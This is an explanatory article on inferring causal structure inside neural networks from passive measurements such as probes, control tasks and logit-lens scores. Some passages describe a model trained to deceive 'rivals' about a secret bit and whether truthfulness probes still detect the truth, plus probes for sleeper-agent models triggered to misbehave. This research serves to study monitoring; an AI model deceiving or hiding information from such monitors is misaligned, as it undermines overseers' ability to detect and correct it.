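# Inferring causes inside neural networks without direct intervention: proxy measurements and causal inference

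## What a hidden property is and why an intervention may be impossible

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the network's outputs on a body of examples come close to the desired ones. Nobody writes the resulting procedure, so a trained network can refuse a request or misread a photograph without anyone knowing what inside it caused the behaviour. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain such behaviour. Its most direct method is to change the suspected cause inside the network, run the network again, and see whether the behaviour changes. Researchers often can't run this experiment and have to infer causes from measurements alone, much as epidemiologists studied smoking without assigning anyone to smoke.

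### A network as a chain of causes

A network computes in stages. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small one as

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

where X is the input and Y the output. H₁ and H₂ are activations, the numbers the network computes at its internal layers for a given input. In a language model X is a prompt and Y a list of probabilities for the next word or piece of a word. A feature is a property of the input, or a direction in the activations, that the network may represent or use: that a sentence is in the past tense, say, or that a request is harmful. Such a feature is a hidden property when researchers can neither read it directly nor set it to a value of their choosing. What they can get hold of is a proxy, a measurable quantity correlated with the hidden property. For harmfulness the proxy might be a human rater's verdict on the prompt,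 or the score of a probe, a small model trained to predict a property from the activations.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable X to a chosen value x and leaves the rest of the system's rules unchanged. A tutorial from the Stanford AI Lab uses the example of a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, keeps the partial sum in an internal unit called L3, and then adds the third. We can test this by copying L3's value from a run on 4, 5, 6, where the partial sum should be 9, into a run on 1, 3, 5, where it should be 4. If the hypothesis is right, the output changes from 9 to 9 + 5 = 14. If the output stays at 9, the partial sum is not in L3, or the network does not use it there.

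This way of talking rests on the structural causal model, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define as a set of variables, a function that computes each one from some of the others and from outside factors, and a probability distribution over the outside factors. A neural network fits this definition with almost no adjustment. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) contains an early proof of this for feedforward networks, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) also uses the graph of the computation as the causal graph for transformers, the design behind most language models. In all of this work, the arrows in the graph describe only the computation and not the world, as *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) points out. For example, if a classifier relies on snow to recognise wolves, snow is a cause of its answer even though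 snow does not cause wolves to be present.

The estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. For Asiaee it is an average of some score over a stated population of inputs and a stated population of interventions, so changing either population changes the claim. Identification means showing that, under stated assumptions, the available data determine the estimand's value. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, illustrate how identification can fail with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. No amount of looking at them or weighing them will tell them apart, but a magnet will do so at once. Their example from language models is a layer whose activations predict refusal very well. Those data do not identify the layer's effect on refusal, because earlier layers may compute something else that drives both the activations and the refusal. Such a common cause is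 called a confounder, and it makes two variables correlate even if neither affects the other.

### What stands in the way of the experiment

It is odd to call a neural network's properties hidden, because anyone with the weights has the network's mechanisms, and Bareinboim and colleagues point out that a scientist who has the mechanisms can compute any causal quantity of interest. The Stanford AI Lab tutorial calls it a paradox that the causal relations between all the components are known exactly but do not answer the questions people have, such as whether a model treats groups fairly. This happens for several separate reasons.

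Outsiders do not have the weights of many widely used models. They have black-box access, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as the ability to send queries and observe outputs without seeing weights or activations. Most third-party evaluations work this way. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, knew of no closed model whose provider releases internal states, and they conclude that closed models cannot support research on internal mechanisms. Even the outputs are hard to interpret, because a commercial product may add hidden instructions, filters and search tools to the network, so something other than the network may cause a refusal. The product may also change. On one test of whether numbers are prime, the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions.

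A user of a closed model can still intervene on the prompt, but this doesn't separate the effects of the model's internal parts. One alternative is to study an open model and assume that the closed one works similarly. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Models that agreed on the answer often disagreed on which parts of the input had produced it, although this gap closed and even reversed on questions that both models answered correctly. Attention patterns, which record how strongly a model draws on each word while processing the others, were very similar across models and carried over better than the other internal signals. But they were a poor guide to causes because they only weakly predicted what happened when the researchers deleted words.

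Access to a network's weights does not reveal where a feature is. In the toy network one unit held the partial sum, but real networks tend to spread a concept over many units and use each unit for several concepts. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a long list of coordinates, mostly zeros, in the hope that each coordinate matches one concept. An experimenter then changes one coordinate and converts the result back into activations. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) explains that the data allow different sets of extracted concepts, and that the same intended change is a different edit to the network under each set. An instruction such as "set honesty to high" therefore does not specify one particular experiment.

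Even when a property's location is known, an edit there may also change other properties. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and topic, and looked for the matching features in two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Judged by correlation, most features tracked a single concept. The researchers then steered the models, adding a direction to the activations during a run to change the output, and divided the effect on the intended concept by the summed effects on all the others. With a standard sparse autoencoder, the ratio averaged 0.29 in Pythia and 0.25 in Gemma, so the combined side effects were more than three times as large as the intended effect. The best autoencoder reached 0.84 in Pythia. These edits were strong, at five times the feature's highest normal value, and gentler ones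 might have smaller side effects. Edits to image classifiers can also have side effects, though on a smaller scale. In *SALVE* (2025), suppressing a "tower" feature lowered accuracy on old petrol pumps, as expected given their column shape, but also slightly raised it on chain saws.

Some causes act during training and can no longer be changed once it ends. For example, the direct way to test whether a model refuses requests because of a particular set of documents in its training data is to train it again without them. Editing the finished model's weights only shows how the network behaves with the edited weights, which may differ from the weights that training on other data would have produced. Michaelov and colleagues note that this kind of research often needs the training data, checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training) and sometimes several runs that differ only in their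 random seed. Most open-weight releases don't include these, but Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM are exceptions.

Interventions can also require too many tests to be practical. To estimate one component's average effect, on a scale from 0 to 1, to within 0.05 at 95% confidence, the basic bound in Asiaee's paper requires ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²), or 738 tests. For 10,000 components, that makes about 7.4 million. Components can also substitute for one another or have an effect only in combination, so pairs need testing too. There are some 50 million pairs, which would take 37 billion tests. A sharper statistical method reduced the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments, which helps a lot with single components but is not nearly enough for pairs. If a feature may sit in any subset of units, even a layer of 100 units has about 10³⁰ subsets to check. Joshi and colleagues add the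 cost of having people label the outputs.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

How much an investigator loses without the experiment depends on the causal question. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted such questions into three levels, which Joshi and colleagues apply to refusal.

At the level of association, one records the activations h at some layer over many prompts, notes whether the model refused (y = 1) or complied with each prompt, and tests whether knowing h changes the probability of refusal, that is, whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). A difference supports the claim that refusal is decodable from this layer, meaning that a probe can predict it from the activations, whether or not the network uses the information. It does not support the stronger claims that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. All evidence at this level is observational,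 meaning that it comes from measurements taken without setting the suspected cause.

At the level of intervention, one replaces h with another value h̃ mid-run, lets the remaining layers work as usual, and compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with the ordinary rate of refusal. If the two differ, changing the activations at this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. Another route through the network might also produce refusal, so the result doesn't show that this layer is the only mechanism. The effect may also fail to hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

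A counterfactual question concerns one case that has already happened. Suppose a jailbreak worked on a harmful prompt x₀, with activations h₀ and compliant answer y₀. We can then ask whether the model would have refused that prompt had the activations been h̃ instead. The answer applies to that one run, and extending it to other prompts requires further assumptions. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes interventional questions as typically forward-looking and counterfactual ones as backward-looking. According to the note *3 layer causal hierarchy*, randomised trials can answer an interventional question, but answering a counterfactual one requires knowing the equations that generate the data, or at least some of their properties.

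Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers who swap activations usually lack such a model, and that most "counterfactual" claims in interpretability are interventional claims worded as counterfactuals. This seems too strict for raw activations. The weights are the equations and the prompt fixes everything else, so running the same prompt with the altered activations gives the answer, provided that any random choice of words stays the same. The objection is stronger for features. "If the model had not interpreted the request as fiction" does not specify which activations would have differed and which would have stayed the same, and the weights do not determine this.

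It is nearly always impossible to answer questions at one level of the causal hierarchy using only data from a lower level, without further assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues prove this and give a medical example of how misleading such data can be. A quarter of a population has a natural resistance to a disease. Most resistant people, and nobody else, have high blood pressure, and doctors tend to give a certain drug to patients with high blood pressure. Of those who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if everyone took the drug, 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. The drug does harm on average, but it looks beneficial because resistant people make up three quarters of those who take it. If researchers have only survival figures and don't know who is resistant, data from more patients would make their estimate more precise but wouldn't correct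 this bias.

### Three graphs behind one correlation

Resistance was the confounder there, and the same possibility hangs over every correlation measured in a network. When two quantities A and B rise and fall together, three arrangements could be responsible:

- A → B: A causes B.
- A ← B: B causes A.
- A ← C → B: some third thing, C, causes both.

Reverse causation is easier to rule out in a network than in a hospital. If A is an activation in an early layer and B is the output, B cannot cause A within a single pass, because the computation runs only from input to output. This does not hold across passes. A language model adds each word it produces to its own input, so the first words of a refusal are among the causes of the activations behind the later words, and a study that averages activations over a whole reply loses this ordering. Outputs also affect early layers during training,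 because errors at the output determine how the early weights change. An early feature may therefore exist only because of its effect on the output earlier in training.

None of this rules out a common cause. Every activation is a function of the same input, so there are many candidates for C. For example, an explicit word in a prompt may raise A and also trigger a refusal by a route that bypasses A. If A and B are units in the same layer, neither can affect the other within a forward pass, so a common cause is the only one of the three arrangements left. The researcher's choice of prompts can also create a correlation. Mueller and colleagues did this on purpose, building collections of sentences in which they controlled how strongly positive sentiment and scientific topics were correlated.

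So the fixed order of computation rules out reverse causation but not hidden common causes, which are more troublesome. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) describes the problem in terms of the information about the effects of interventions that is missing from observations. In the simple causal models it studies, knowing the graph is enough to work out those effects from observations, provided every combination of values has some chance of occurring. With hidden common causes, some of the information is still missing even when we know how the observed variables connect, and the missing amount grows in proportion to the number of variables.

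### Where the variation comes from

Networks also violate the condition about combinations of values. In Asiaee's chain, the input and the intervention together determine every activation and the output. Chatbots give different replies to the same prompt mainly because the surrounding software draws words at random from the probabilities the network produces, though differences in hardware and numerical precision can add a little variation.

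Determinism mostly makes it harder to infer causes in a network by observation alone. In a hospital, two patients with the same blood pressure may get different treatments because they saw different doctors, and statisticians rely on such accidental variation. A network has none. For a unit A in the second layer, the first layer is a common cause of both A and the output, because it also drives A's neighbours, which can affect the output themselves. The standard remedy is to compare cases in which the common cause is the same and A differs, but no such cases exist because A is a function of the first layer. One can hold something coarser constant, such as the topic of the prompt, and A will then vary, but whatever makes it vary is also in the prompt and may itself be a confounder.

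An observer who cannot intervene inside the network therefore has to look beyond the single pass for variation across inputs, during training, or between networks. Joshi and colleagues draw a related distinction between data in which the causes vary while the mechanism stays the same and data in which the mechanism varies. New prompts give the first kind, while training and comparisons between networks give the second, even with the same prompts, because the weights differ.

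Most indirect evidence relies on inputs, because they are the easiest to work with. Researchers use probes to find properties that vary with the activations from prompt to prompt. Dependence tests check whether the output still varies with a feature when other properties of the input are held constant, and they can work without access to the weights. If researchers suspect a hidden common cause, they can sometimes correct for it with measured proxies, or at least bound its possible effect. All these methods are weakened by the fact that inputs vary in many ways at once. Even rewriting a sentence from the past tense into the present changes its words as well as its tense.

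Training can create a natural experiment, in which something other than the researcher assigns the cause in a way that allows a fair comparison. This can happen when chance or an administrative cutoff determines which examples a network is trained on, or when. Researchers can also use checkpoints saved during training to find when an internal structure forms and when an ability appears. If both appear at the same time, one may have caused the other, or a third change may have caused both.

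Researchers can compare many trained networks, treating each as a single case, like a patient in a medical study, to see whether those with some internal property behave differently from those without it. The comparison is fairly clean when the networks differ only in their random seed. Models from different companies differ in size, data, design and later training, any of which could cause both the property and the behavior.

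## What a probe's success says about cause and effect

Researchers who record a network's activations usually begin with a probe. To find out whether a language model keeps track of parts of speech, for example, they run it on sentences whose words carry labels such as noun or verb, record the activations h at some layer for each word, and fit the probe to predict the label from h. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the common linear version as

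ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where W is a matrix of weights, b a vector of constants, and g a function that turns the resulting scores into probabilities for the possible labels. Training adjusts W and b and leaves the network itself alone. The researchers then score the probe on examples it did not train on. They often report accuracy, or, for yes-or-no properties, the AUROC, which is the chance that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

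### What random labels rule out

A probe can score well on part-of-speech tagging even if the network has done no grammatical processing, because activations usually contain enough information to identify the current word, and the probe can memorise each word's usual label. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a check for this, called a control task. Every word in the vocabulary gets a random label from the same 45 part-of-speech tags used in the real task, and keeps that label wherever it appears. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe has to recognise each word and remember its label. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

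Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. On its first layer, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more flexible probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The extra flexibility barely improved accuracy on the real tags but let the probe memorise many more of the random ones. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units gave 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and raised selectivity to 16.6 points.

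The layers also ranked differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Probes on ELMo's second layer were slightly less accurate than those on the first, at 96.6%, but more selective, at 31.4 points. Probes on a version of the network whose upper layers had never been trained were almost as accurate, at 96.3%, but their selectivity was only 20.6 points. Accuracy alone would suggest that training had added almost nothing to the second layer.

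Two papers raise good objections to the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has a single label in the control task, so the control rewards pure memorisation and hardly resembles language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the activations came from a network with random weights, which wouldn't happen if only the probe mattered. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the activations, and it seems best to treat it as a comparison with one particular shortcut.

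The right control depends on the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an intermediate state of a language model leads to success. Such a probe could decode only the state's position and predict the success rate typical of that position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, so that position remains as informative as before but nothing else helps. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

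A probe that passes such a test has found information that the suspected shortcut can't explain. The test doesn't show what later layers do with that information, and the information's presence and its use can change differently during training. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, tracked 12 linguistic properties through 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. Selectivity usually rose and then levelled off. They also measured how sensitive the model's prediction error was to small changes along the probe's directions, compared with a control. For many properties, this sensitivity peaked early and then declined while the property remained just as decodable.

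### Encoding and decoding

Neuroscientists met the same difficulty with brain recordings. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) worked out which causal conclusions such data support in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*. They distinguish encoding models, which predict brain activity X from an experimental condition C, from decoding models, which predict C from X. A probe is a decoding model. They also distinguish stimulus-based from response-based experiments. In a stimulus-based experiment, the condition is a stimulus S, such as a sound, which precedes the activity and which the experimenter can assign at random. In a response-based experiment, it is a response R, such as a hand movement, which follows the activity and which the experimenter cannot assign.

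The activity consists of several measured features, X₁, X₂, and so on. A feature is relevant in an encoding model if it varies with the condition. It is relevant in a decoding model if the best possible prediction of the condition gets worse without it, even when all the other features are available. The second definition is a test of conditional independence, which researchers can also apply using only a network's inputs and outputs.

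Only the encoding model in a stimulus-based experiment has an unambiguous causal interpretation. If a feature varies with a randomly assigned stimulus, the stimulus affects it, because random assignment rules out reverse causation and a common cause. Weichwald and colleagues conclude that a feature that doesn't vary with the stimulus is not an effect of it. In a response-based experiment, a feature that varies with the response may cause the response or share a cause with it.

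A small example shows why decoding models are harder to interpret. In the graph S → X₁ ← X₂, the stimulus S and a second variable X₂ both affect X₁. Let S and X₂ be independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, with X₁ = S + X₂. Someone who sees only X₁ knows S when X₁ is 0 or 2 but has to guess when it is 1, which happens half the time, so they are right in 75% of cases. If they also see X₂, they can compute S = X₁ − X₂ and are always right. X₂ is therefore relevant for decoding, even though the stimulus has no effect on it, because it accounts for the variation in X₁ that has nothing to do with S.

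Suppose a stimulus S affects X₁, which in turn affects X₂ (S → X₁ → X₂). X₁ matches S in 90% of cases and X₂ matches X₁ in 90% of cases, so X₂ matches S in 82%. A decoder that has X₁ is already right 90% of the time, and adding X₂ can't improve on that. A decoding model would therefore class X₂ as irrelevant even though it is an effect of S.

The same thing happens with responses. In X₂ → X₁ ← H → R, where H is unmeasured, X₁ and X₂ both help to predict the response, but neither causes it. In X₂ → X₁ → R, X₂ does cause the response, but the decoder doesn't need it once X₁ is known. Weichwald and colleagues relate these cases to an earlier finding by Haufe and colleagues that a linear decoder can give a large weight to a feature that doesn't carry the signal and a small weight to one that does.

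Fitting both kinds of model to the same data allows some further conclusions:

| Varies with the condition (encoding) | Needed for prediction (decoding) | If the condition is a stimulus | If the condition is a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An effect, direct or indirect | Possibly a cause |
| Yes | No | An indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but helps to interpret other features | Not a cause, but helps to interpret other features |
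| No | No | Neither | Neither |

"Direct" here means that no other measured feature lies in between, so measuring more features can turn a direct effect into an indirect one.

Weichwald and colleagues applied the rules to electrical recordings from 17 people instructed on a screen either to rest or to plan an arm movement. The strength of a slow rhythm varied with the instruction in all six brain sources they analysed, but only two sources, in areas for movement and for vision, were needed to decode the instruction. They concluded that at least one of these two was a direct effect of the instruction and that the other four were indirect effects. The claim about the four depends on treating a failure to find a dependence as evidence that there is none. The p-values ranged from 0.126 to 0.787, and the threshold for accepting independence was 0.10, so the lowest only just passed. Weichwald and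 colleagues warn that more data or a more powerful test could change such a conclusion.

### The rules applied to a network

A neural network allows both kinds of experiment at once, because a property of the prompt is a stimulus, the output is a response, and the activations lie between them. Researchers know the order of computation and can assign the property at random, for example by having a program flip a coin to decide whether the subject of each sentence is singular or plural.

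The examples with X₁ and X₂ concern individual features inside a decoder, which correspond to the individual units a probe reads. The score of the whole probe is easier to interpret. If a probe beats chance on new prompts, the layer as a whole varies with the property, which is the same dependence that an encoding model looks for. Weichwald and colleagues make this point about decoders that read a whole patch of brain at once. So if researchers assigned the property at random, a successful probe shows that the property affects the layer, though it doesn't identify the units responsible. If the prompts come from the web, the probe may be picking up anything that tends to accompany the property. Even with random assignment, the measured effect includes the effects of everything the edit changes in the prompt, not just the property.

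Most of the other rules need an assumption called faithfulness, which is that the data contain no independences beyond those the causal graph implies. In a chain A → B → C, the graph implies that once we know B, knowing A doesn't help us predict C. Faithfulness rules out extra independences, such as those that arise when two effects cancel exactly. Weichwald and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that such coincidences have probability zero unless something about the system makes them more likely. The structure of a neural network does make them more likely, because each layer is an exact function of the one before.

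A network with two layers of one unit each shows the problem. In Asiaee's notation, let H₂ = max(0, H₁), a very common operation in neural networks, and let the probability that the model refuses a request increase with H₂. The true graph is H₁ → H₂ → refusal, so H₂ is the direct cause and H₁ acts only through it. But H₂ can be calculated from H₁, so it adds nothing to a decoder that already has H₁. Because H₂ varies with refusal but is unnecessary for predicting it, the rule in the second row of the table wrongly classifies it as not a direct cause. If instead H₂ = 2H₁, each unit can be calculated from the other, so neither adds anything to a decoder that has the other, and under the same rule neither is a direct cause.

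A linear probe may hide this. It cannot compute max(0, H₁) from H₁, so adding H₂ may well improve its predictions and make H₂ look relevant. That result reflects what the probe can calculate and would change with a more flexible probe.

*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) describes the same failure for any chain in which the first variable determines the second. The PC algorithm, a standard procedure for recovering causal graphs from data, would treat the extra independence as evidence that no arrow joins the second variable to the third. *Factored space models* (2024) considers a variable that is the average of several others and affects another variable downstream, and shows that no causal graph has exactly the right independences. Interpretability researchers often define a feature as a weighted sum of units, so they regularly meet this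 case. According to *Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (2021), a method that uses data from interventions does not strictly need faithfulness, but this does not help researchers who cannot intervene.

The rules can also fail when effects cancel out. Suppose a model reports a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to allies and falsely to rivals, and half the prompts come from each. Over all the prompts, the model answers 1 equally often whether the bit is 0 or 1. A unit that stores the bit is therefore independent of the answer, and the rules would classify it as not a cause, although flipping the bit flips the answer every time. Faithfulness is not needed, however, to conclude that a randomly assigned property of the input affects an activation that varies with it.

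### When two properties have the same labels

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game to find out what probes for truthfulness measure. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, and a speaker who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model answers with one of two letters whose meanings change on every trial, so a probe can't succeed just by reading the model's next letter. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for deceiving rivals until it answered every rival falsely in the evaluation.

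A probe for the true bit, trained only on conversations with allies, had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, averaged over three training runs. In every conversation with an ally, the true bit is also the answer that the task prescribes, so a probe trained to detect the prescribed answer would have the same labels and be the same probe. With rivals, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the truth, so the probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to exactly 1. The same result could therefore be reported as an AUROC of 0.994 for detecting the prescribed answer, and it does not show that the model learned to hide the truth from the probe.

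Jayabahu then trained probes on conversations with both allies and rivals, where the labels differ, and their AUROC was 1.000 in all three runs on the same activations. These probes also had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal numbers, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The bit was clearly still decodable, but it might have been just a copy of the number in the prompt. To test this, Jayabahu had the model work out the bit by comparing two queue lengths. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and rose to 1.000 in later layers, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying, although none of the models deceived reliably in that version.

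Ordinary validation would not have revealed the ambiguity. In another experiment, Jayabahu changed the wording of the instructions to Llama-3.1-8B and compared a probe trained on the new wording with one trained on a reference wording. For one wording, both probes classified new conversations with allies perfectly, but on the same conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. A control task with random labels wouldn't have helped either, because two properties with identical labels also have identical selectivity. The labels also don't determine which property a probe will follow. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, probes trained on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth.

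Varying the two properties separately in the probe's training examples solves this problem, but it requires labelled examples of deception, which the people monitoring a model may not have until they catch it deceiving. Even then, the probe's success doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe finds. Steering the deceptive Gemma model along the direction of the better probe, for instance, made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

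### Decodable quantities that seem to have no effect

Even a probe that measures the right property can mislead us about how the network does its task. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets, such as ([{}]). Each closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still open. The basic task had 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. The networks had two layers, each with one attention head, and got at least 98.2% of closing brackets right when the matching opening bracket was 10 or more positions back.

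Sharma and colleagues probed the activations for nesting depth, the distance between brackets in the nesting structure, and the identity of the most recent open bracket. The network needs the last of these to close a bracket correctly, and a probe decoded it with 100% accuracy. Predicted and true depth had a correlation of 0.67. For distance, the correlation was only 0.35 and the probe's predictions were less accurate than always guessing the average, so this is weak evidence that distance can be decoded.

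They then intervened by removing the directions that the depth probe had found. This made no difference to accuracy in four harder versions of the task, even though the probe explained between 71% and 89% of the variation in depth there. Removing the two main directions for distance in the basic network also had no effect, while removing two random directions lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. In contrast, accuracy in the harder versions fell by 97 points when they stopped the second layer from attending to the matching open bracket, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked attention to a random position.

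The network may still use depth and distance. Attention works by comparing two vectors, a query and a key. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probe's directions from these vectors, the share of attention on the correct bracket dropped by at least 0.78, so they infer that the attention mechanism probably does use this information. The original edit may have had a smaller effect because the probes read activations from the final layer, and an edit made there may come after attention has already located the matching bracket. Removing the probe's direction for the open bracket also had a much smaller effect than blocking attention, although the network certainly needs information about which bracket is open.

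Barez and colleagues also urge caution because a network may hold the same information in several places and keep working when one copy is gone. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction therefore doesn't test whether the network needs the information, and recommends fitting the probe again. Its probes on bracket sequences reached 100% accuracy, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed between 24.15% and 24.32%, close to the baseline of 24.23%. This result rules out memorisation by the probe but leaves open whether the network uses the information.

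### Predicting activations from features

Some of these problems come from the direction of the prediction, and one response is to reverse it. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, predict the activations from a list of known features, using a linear regression that penalises large coefficients. They then refit the regression without one group of features and measure how much more of the variation in the activations goes unexplained. This method, which they call an encoding probe, puts different features on a common scale and accounts for correlations between them.

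The encoding probe's results differ noticeably from those of ordinary probes. In wav2vec2, a model trained on recorded speech, leaving out the speaker's identity made less difference to the encoding probe than leaving out the speech sounds. Yet an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. In the top layers of a version trained further to recognise speakers, speaker identity accounted for nearly all the variation and speech sounds for almost none, although an ordinary probe could still decode the sounds.

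Shen and colleagues also addressed the concern behind the first control tasks, that grammar is decodable only because each word tends to have its own grammatical role. In the language model BERT, leaving out grammatical features made the activations harder to predict, even when information about the words was still included, though the words contributed more than the grammatical features did. Such rankings depend partly on how researchers describe each feature, since a long, detailed description can explain more variation than a short one.

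An encoding model supports causal conclusions when researchers assign the stimulus at random, which Shen and colleagues did not do. Their recordings were audiobooks, so a speaker's identity may correlate with a microphone or reading style that is missing from the feature list, and the regression would attribute the effects of that microphone or style to the speaker. They say their method remains observational. The method also measures how much of the variation in activations a feature explains, but a later layer may ignore a direction with a lot of variation or depend heavily on one with very little.

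### What randomised inputs can establish

An association is enough for some purposes, such as detection. Barez and colleagues describe a probe for "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. The probe's direction came from a handful of questions about whether the model was doing something dangerous, paired with the answers yes and no, and it detected triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%. Such a probe can work even if its direction doesn't correspond to anything that causes the misbehaviour, as long as the association holds in the conditions where people use it.

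For causal claims, the source of the variation in the inputs matters more than the type of probe. In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues used a program to generate sentences from a template. Each sentence had one subject and up to three distracting nouns, and the program set the grammatical number of each (singular or plural) independently and at random. The network had to choose the verb form that agreed with the subject. A probe decoded the subject's number with at least 99% accuracy. Because the program set that number independently of the distracting nouns, the result is good evidence that the subject's number affects the activations. This inference does not require faithfulness or a correct guess about which units carry the information.

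To learn how the information reached the verb, the researchers had to intervene. They blocked attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer, and accuracy dropped to chance in three of the four networks they had trained. In the fourth, part of the information passed through the first layer, and accuracy collapsed only when they blocked both routes. The probe had been at least 99% accurate in all four networks, so its score did not reveal this difference.

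## How well passive measurements predict the results of interventions

A passive measurement is easiest to judge in a network where researchers can also intervene. They take the measurement, change the suspected cause, and check how well the measurement predicts the effect of the change across many cases. If it predicts well, it gives some evidence about causes in similar cases where researchers can't intervene. In 2026, researchers made several such comparisons and found correlations ranging from about 0.9 to nearly zero.

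### Predicting which concepts steering can change

The last step of a language model multiplies the final layer's activations by a matrix, the unembedding, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies this matrix early, to the activations of a middle layer, to see which word the model would predict if it stopped there. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, turned the lens into an accuracy score. For N prompts with correct next words t₁ to t_N, the score at layer ℓ is

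A(ℓ) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ argmaxᵥ (W · LayerNorm(hᵢ))ᵥ = tᵢ ]

where hᵢ stands for the activations at that layer on prompt i, LayerNorm rescales them as the model does before its last step, and W is the unembedding. The bracket counts 1 if the highest-scoring word v is the correct one and 0 otherwise, so A is the share of prompts on which the lens already gives the right answer. Unlike a probe, it needs no training.

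To intervene, Billa split each concept's prompts by answer, such as "Europe" or "Asia", and used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a steering direction. Adding this direction on prompts with the other answer raises the target word's probability by an amount ΔP. The main test used 24 concepts (23 in some models), each with two possible one-word answers, equal numbers of prompts per answer and consistent wording. In five models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, the rank correlation between a concept's highest A at any layer and its largest ΔP was between 0.86 and 0.91.

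The matched design matters a lot. Across a mixed set of concepts that differed in number of possible answers, prompt format and group size, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Predicting whether steering will work for an arbitrary concept is probably closer to the mixed case than to the matched one.

Part of the high correlation also comes from concepts that the lens did not detect and for which steering had no effect. Among concepts with A above 0.1, the correlation dropped to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. Each of these figures is based on only 9 to 14 concepts.

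Depth may confound comparisons between layers, because both the lens score and the effect of steering tend to rise towards the output. Billa measured both at all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B for five broader families of prompts, including arithmetic and geography. The rank correlation across these 130 points was 0.78. The partial correlation controlling for depth was 0.51, so depth explains some but not all of the relationship.

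The lens predicts steering because its score uses the unembedding, which is also part of how steering affects the output. Between a late layer and the output, the model's computation is roughly linear, so the effect of adding a direction depends mainly on which words the unembedding scores highly for that direction. The concept of even and odd numbers is an exception that supports this explanation. Its lens score reached about 0.27, but steering raised the probability of the target word by less than 0.01. When Billa applied the unembedding to the steering direction, more than 13,000 words scored higher than "odd".

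An ordinary trained probe was much less useful for choosing where to steer. In Gemma-2-2B, the probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect. For sequences such as the days of the week, steering at the probe's most accurate layer raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.35 at the best layer for steering.

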